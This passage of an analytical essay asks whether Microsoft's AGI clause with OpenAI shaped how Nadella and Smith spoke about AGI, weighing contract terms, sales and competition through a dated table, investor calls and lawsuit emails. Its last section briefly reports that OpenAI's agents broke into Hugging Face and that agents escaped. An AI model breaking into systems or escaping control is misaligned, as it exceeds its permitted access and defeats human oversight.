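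If AI's progress changed the executives' minds, their views should have changed after new models and accidents rather than around contract dates, and people with no stake in the clause should have become more worried at about the same time.

If competition with OpenAI and Anthropic shaped what the executives said, we would expect them to warn about the power of a few model developers. These warnings should grow stronger as the two companies sell more office software, regardless of the contract's AGI terms, and should continue after April 2026.

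### The statements and the terms then in force

| Date | Statement | What AGI could have cost Microsoft at the time | Does the contract explain it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Nadella's book mentions "birthing a new species" | Nothing, as there was no clause | No | Belief |
| February 2023 | Nadella warns of "runaway AI" | Rights to AGI and later technology | No | Belief |
| May 2023 | Smith proposes safety brakes and licenses | Rights to AGI and later technology | No | AI's progress |
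| June 2023 | Nadella is not worried about AGI arriving quickly | Rights to AGI and later technology | No | Belief |
| November 2023 | Smith rules out AGI within 12 months | Rights to AGI and later technology | Possibly | Belief, sales |
| February 2025 | Nadella mocks self-declared AGI and proposes the growth test | Rights to AGI and later technology | Yes | Belief, sales, competition |
| October 2025 | Nadella calls the term AGI "nonsensical" | Exclusivity, research access and a share of OpenAI's revenue | Partly | Belief, sales |
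| November 2025 | Nadella says superintelligence needs five to eight breakthroughs | Exclusivity, research access and a share of OpenAI's revenue | Partly | Belief |
| January 2026 | Nadella says AI must do "something useful" | Exclusivity, research access and a share of OpenAI's revenue | Partly | Sales |
| June 2026 | Nadella keeps the growth test and warns about a few dominant models | Perhaps research access | No | Belief, competition |
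| September to October 2026 | Nadella supports slower development and says alignment "seems elusive" | Perhaps research access | No | AI's progress |
| November 2026 | Nadella calls himself "AGI-pilled" | Perhaps research access | Possibly | AI's progress, competition |
| December 2026 | Smith says AI is "slipping beyond our control" | Perhaps research access | No | AI's progress |

The contract explains the February 2025 remark well, but most of the others poorly. AGI threatened Microsoft's rights in 2023 too, but Nadella did not play it down then. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft’s CEO says A.I. could help humanity create a ‘utopia’*, reported his warning about "runaway AI" about two weeks after Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Four months later he said a quick arrival of AGI would not worry him. It is fair to reply that few people expected OpenAI to declare AGI in 2023, so he had nothing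 to guard against yet. But that limits the suspicion that the contract shaped his remarks to the period when OpenAI was talking about a declaration.

The predicted softening in late 2025 did not happen. On October 28, the day the new contract guaranteed Microsoft access to OpenAI's models through 2032, Nadella still called the term AGI "nonsensical". According to TBPN Digest, he also argued on technical grounds that raising a system's reliability from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99% may take far longer than headline benchmarks suggest. He wanted to know whether programmers could trust an AI agent's code as they trust a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. The new terms gave him less reason to play down AGI, but he still had some, because AGI could still have cost Microsoft money.

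Nadella's statements in June 2026 are more informative, because by then a declaration of AGI could no longer stop OpenAI's payments. In a live interview with the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, he said "this is not going to end well" if models kept improving while the economy grew at 2%. The transcript site CEOInterviews.AI published the interview as *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026). According to the site's summary, 10% growth was still his benchmark for AGI. In another interview, apparently from the same month, he told the podcast Latent Space that "the true eval" was whether people could do things they valued.

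This is good but not conclusive evidence that the growth test was more than a bargaining tool. Nadella had defended the test in public for over a year, so dropping it within weeks of the new contract would have looked opportunistic.

Sales and competition also explain what Nadella said after April better than the contract does. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'* (Moore, 2026) reports that he compared AI with the early years of globalization. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reports that when he called for human control of superintelligence in September, he also wanted businesses to have more control over the models they use. Microsoft sells tools that give businesses this control. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, found Nadella's December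 essay on the cost of AI persuasive, but also convenient for Microsoft, which offers Copilot.

### What they said when the clause came up

On an investor call on October 29, 2025, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley pointed out that AGI was still part of the OpenAI agreement and asked Nadella whether AGI or anything else could weaken Microsoft's position. According to Microsoft's transcript, Nadella said the new agreement made the company's rights more certain, even about the definition of AGI. He expected AI to remain "jagged" for a long time and did not think that AGI, "as defined, at least, by us in our contract", would arrive any time soon.

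Nadella's answer on the call was narrower than the version Brad Gerstner repeated to him on the BG2 podcast two days later, that nobody was close to AGI. The difference matters because the contract's definition of AGI may still have required the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. When another analyst on the call asked about a $4.1 billion item connected with OpenAI, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the increase came entirely from Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses. A company losing that much could fall far short of the profit condition even if its models were extremely capable. Nadella could therefore have expected very powerful AI soon and still have answered investors honestly.

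The remark shows he had the contract's definition in mind when he talked about AGI, though Weiss had just brought up the contract. It does not suggest he was hiding his real forecast. Investors can sue over misleading statements, so an executive on such a call has good reason to specify which definition he means.

The Hard Fork hosts asked Nadella in June 2026 what Microsoft had gained from the revised deal. He mentioned its shares in OpenAI, OpenAI's business as a large customer, the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032 and the freedom to build its own models. He did not mention the end of the AGI clause, which was valuable to Microsoft because AGI can no longer interrupt OpenAI's payments. Those payments are capped at $38 billion under the new deal, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire relayed. Perhaps the clause mattered less to Nadella than outsiders assumed,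 or he saw no benefit in admitting that it had worried him.

Smith does not appear to have discussed the clause in public, but he knew how much money was at stake. His January 2023 memo projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's investment. He also took part in choosing OpenAI's new directors, who would have the power to declare AGI. On November 21, 2023, nine days before he ruled out AGI within a year, he and Nadella exchanged messages with Altman about candidates. GeekWire reports that Smith called one proposed board "too risky" because Altman's future would depend on Larry Summers, whom Smith considered "mercurial".

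Those messages were about protecting Altman and keeping competitors away. Nadella later testified that he had opposed Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to rivals. The messages GeekWire quotes do not mention AGI. The contract also isn't needed to explain Smith's forecast, since hardly any experts expected AGI by the end of 2024.

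### The negotiations in 2025

The Wall Street Journal's reporting connects Nadella's February podcast remark to the contract more closely than anything he said himself. According to the newspaper's account of the private talks, quoted in Siegler's commentary *Hey Jealousy*, Microsoft's negotiators told OpenAI that current technology was nowhere near AGI. Nadella's remark surprised OpenAI's executives. Over the previous year, some of their colleagues had raised the possibility of using the clause.

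Nadella was therefore saying in public roughly what his negotiators were saying in private. Private statements often reveal whether someone means what they say in public, but these do not help much. The negotiators were speaking to the other party to the contract, and their position could save Microsoft a lot of money, so they would have said the same whether or not they believed it.

By mid-2025 Microsoft was refusing to approve OpenAI's restructuring because it wanted the clause removed, according to a report by The Information summarized in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Microsoft had reason to fight the clause even if it thought AGI was far away, because OpenAI's board could wrongly declare that AGI had been reached. The clause would have seemed more unreasonable to Nadella the less he believed AGI was imminent.

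Mocking AGI in public added little to the leverage Microsoft already had over OpenAI. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company's approval rights covered OpenAI's restructuring, and GeekWire reports that a large SoftBank investment depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year. The mockery could still have reassured customers who were worried about losing OpenAI's models.

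Hwang (2025), writing within days of the interview, interpreted it differently and thought Nadella was addressing Altman because OpenAI wanted to dominate the market for business AI and agents. This was a plausible guess about Nadella's intentions. Competition was thus already a possible explanation for his remarks in February 2025, well before he warned about dominant models.

### Emails and testimony from Musk's lawsuit

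Microsoft's doubts about AGI are older than the clause. In January 2018, eighteen months before the first investment, its executives discussed by email whether to give OpenAI more computing power. Harry Shum, then head of Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited OpenAI the previous year. Eric Horvitz, now its chief scientific officer, had proposed working together on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans". Nobody at Microsoft had a contractual reason to play down AGI then, and the emails were not meant for the public.

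The emails are evidence about the company's culture more than about Nadella, who received at least some of them but is not quoted on AGI. He and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, later decided to invest because they thought OpenAI's work on language models was promising.

An email from April 2022 supports the competition explanation. As Microsoft prepared to invest more in OpenAI, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the 1980s IBM sold personal computers that ran Microsoft's operating system, but Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella testified on May 11, 2026, that Microsoft had been "outsourcing" much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

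Nadella therefore had a reason unrelated to AGI to resist OpenAI's power. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* argues that Microsoft could give up its exclusive license in 2026 only because it had alternatives, including three new models of its own. Those alternatives were not the only reason, since Microsoft also received payments that AGI could not interrupt. But the models do show that Microsoft was preparing to depend less on OpenAI.

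No email has emerged in which Nadella or Smith told colleagues to play down AGI because of the contract. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents, and neither its account of them nor its report on Nadella's testimony describes one. Musk's lawyers selected the documents to show that Microsoft had put its own interests first, so they would probably have welcomed such an email. Its absence is only modest evidence against a deliberate plan, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, not the clause, and an executive does not need written instructions to avoid saying something that could cost the company money.

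### "Us", the 2017 book and Altman's view

The wording of Nadella's February remark gives some support to the suspicion that the contract shaped it. Patel had asked what Microsoft would do with so much AI, and he mentioned AGI only in passing. Nadella brought up "self-claiming" AGI on his own, and the contract made such a declaration by an AI company dangerous for Microsoft.

But he said "us", not "them" or "OpenAI". In the same answer he said "we get a little bit ahead of ourselves" with AGI hype and "we'll be fine as an industry", so he seems to have been criticizing the whole industry, including Microsoft, which could not trigger the clause by claiming to have built AGI. His use of "us" is only weak evidence, however, because a polite executive might also say "us" when criticizing a partner.

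Nadella's book suggests that he did not always dismiss very powerful AI. In 2017, two years before the clause, he wrote about "birthing a new species" whose intelligence might have no upper limits. When Patel read this back to him in 2025, Nadella did not disown it, though doing so would have suited Microsoft's position on AGI.

The book can also support the suspicion that the contract shaped what Nadella said. He wrote about limitless intelligence before the clause, mocked AGI while the clause was in force and became "AGI-pilled" after it ended. But he also spoke warmly of AGI in 2023 and kept the growth test in June 2026, which makes the pattern less striking.

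The contract gave Altman the opposite incentive from Nadella's. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI, but in August 2025, with the clause still in force, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Nadella could therefore have made his similar complaint without a contractual motive. The comparison is only suggestive, because Altman may have had other motives, such as calming the negotiations.

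### Ten percent growth and $100 billion in profits

Nadella's growth test looks a little like the contract's profit condition, since both define AGI by money. The Decoder confused the two in 2025 when it wrote that Nadella was focusing on measurable returns and had reportedly set an "AGI limit" of $100 billion in profit. But the $100 billion came from OpenAI's caps on early investors' profits.

The growth test measures whether the whole world is getting richer much faster, while the profit condition is met if OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay its early investors, including Microsoft. Nadella wanted most of the gains from faster growth to go to companies that use AI.

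Growth of 10% would add about $10 trillion to the world economy in a single year, or 100 times the profit threshold. OpenAI could reach that $100 billion threshold by earning $20 billion a year for five years, but each year's profit would be only 0.02% of world output, too little to see in growth figures. If competition kept AI cheap, the world economy could also grow at 10% while OpenAI earned almost nothing.

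Anyone trying to protect Microsoft would prefer the growth test because it is much harder to pass. But as far as anyone has reported, the contract did not include that test, and Nadella could not add it by mentioning it on a podcast. His remark probably would not have influenced a judge much either, since he made it years after the companies signed.

Hood's emails suggest that Microsoft did not at first see the caps on investors' returns as much of a limit. In July 2019 she wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure, whatever it earned on its capped investment. OpenAI could remain a large Azure customer after reaching AGI, so the clause threatened less of Microsoft's income than it might seem. Microsoft would still have lost the models behind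 its own products.

### Why the later change of tone proves little

The end of the clause was one of many changes in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. AI solved famous mathematical problems in the following months, and Anthropic began competing with Microsoft's office software. Any of these could have made Nadella take AGI more seriously. He used the phrase "AGI-pilled" while answering a question about Anthropic's products, not about OpenAI or the contract.

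Dario Amodei, who was never bound by the clause, also became more worried in those months. Smith's change of tone is even easier to explain without the clause, because he cited the escaped agents, the cyberattacks and the weaknesses in encryption as his reasons. Nadella's stated reasons were that making models larger had worked far better than he expected and had not made them aligned.

The timing alone is weak evidence, as a rough calculation with invented probabilities shows. Suppose an observer starts with a 40% belief that the contract strongly shaped Nadella's earlier tone. The observer thinks his tone had a 70% chance of changing by the end of 2026 if so, and a 50% chance if not, since AI was improving anyway. Seeing the change should raise the 40% only to 48%. Suppose the observer also thinks Nadella had a 40% chance of keeping the growth test in June if the contract had shaped his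 tone, and an 80% chance otherwise. He did keep it, so the estimate falls to 32%. Someone more suspicious of executives would choose different probabilities.

The executives' views may also have shaped the contract. If Microsoft's leaders had privately started to expect AGI sooner, they would have had more reason to give up exclusivity in exchange for payments that would continue even if AGI were achieved. Nadella's change of mind would then have helped to end the clause, even though he announced his new view more than six months later.
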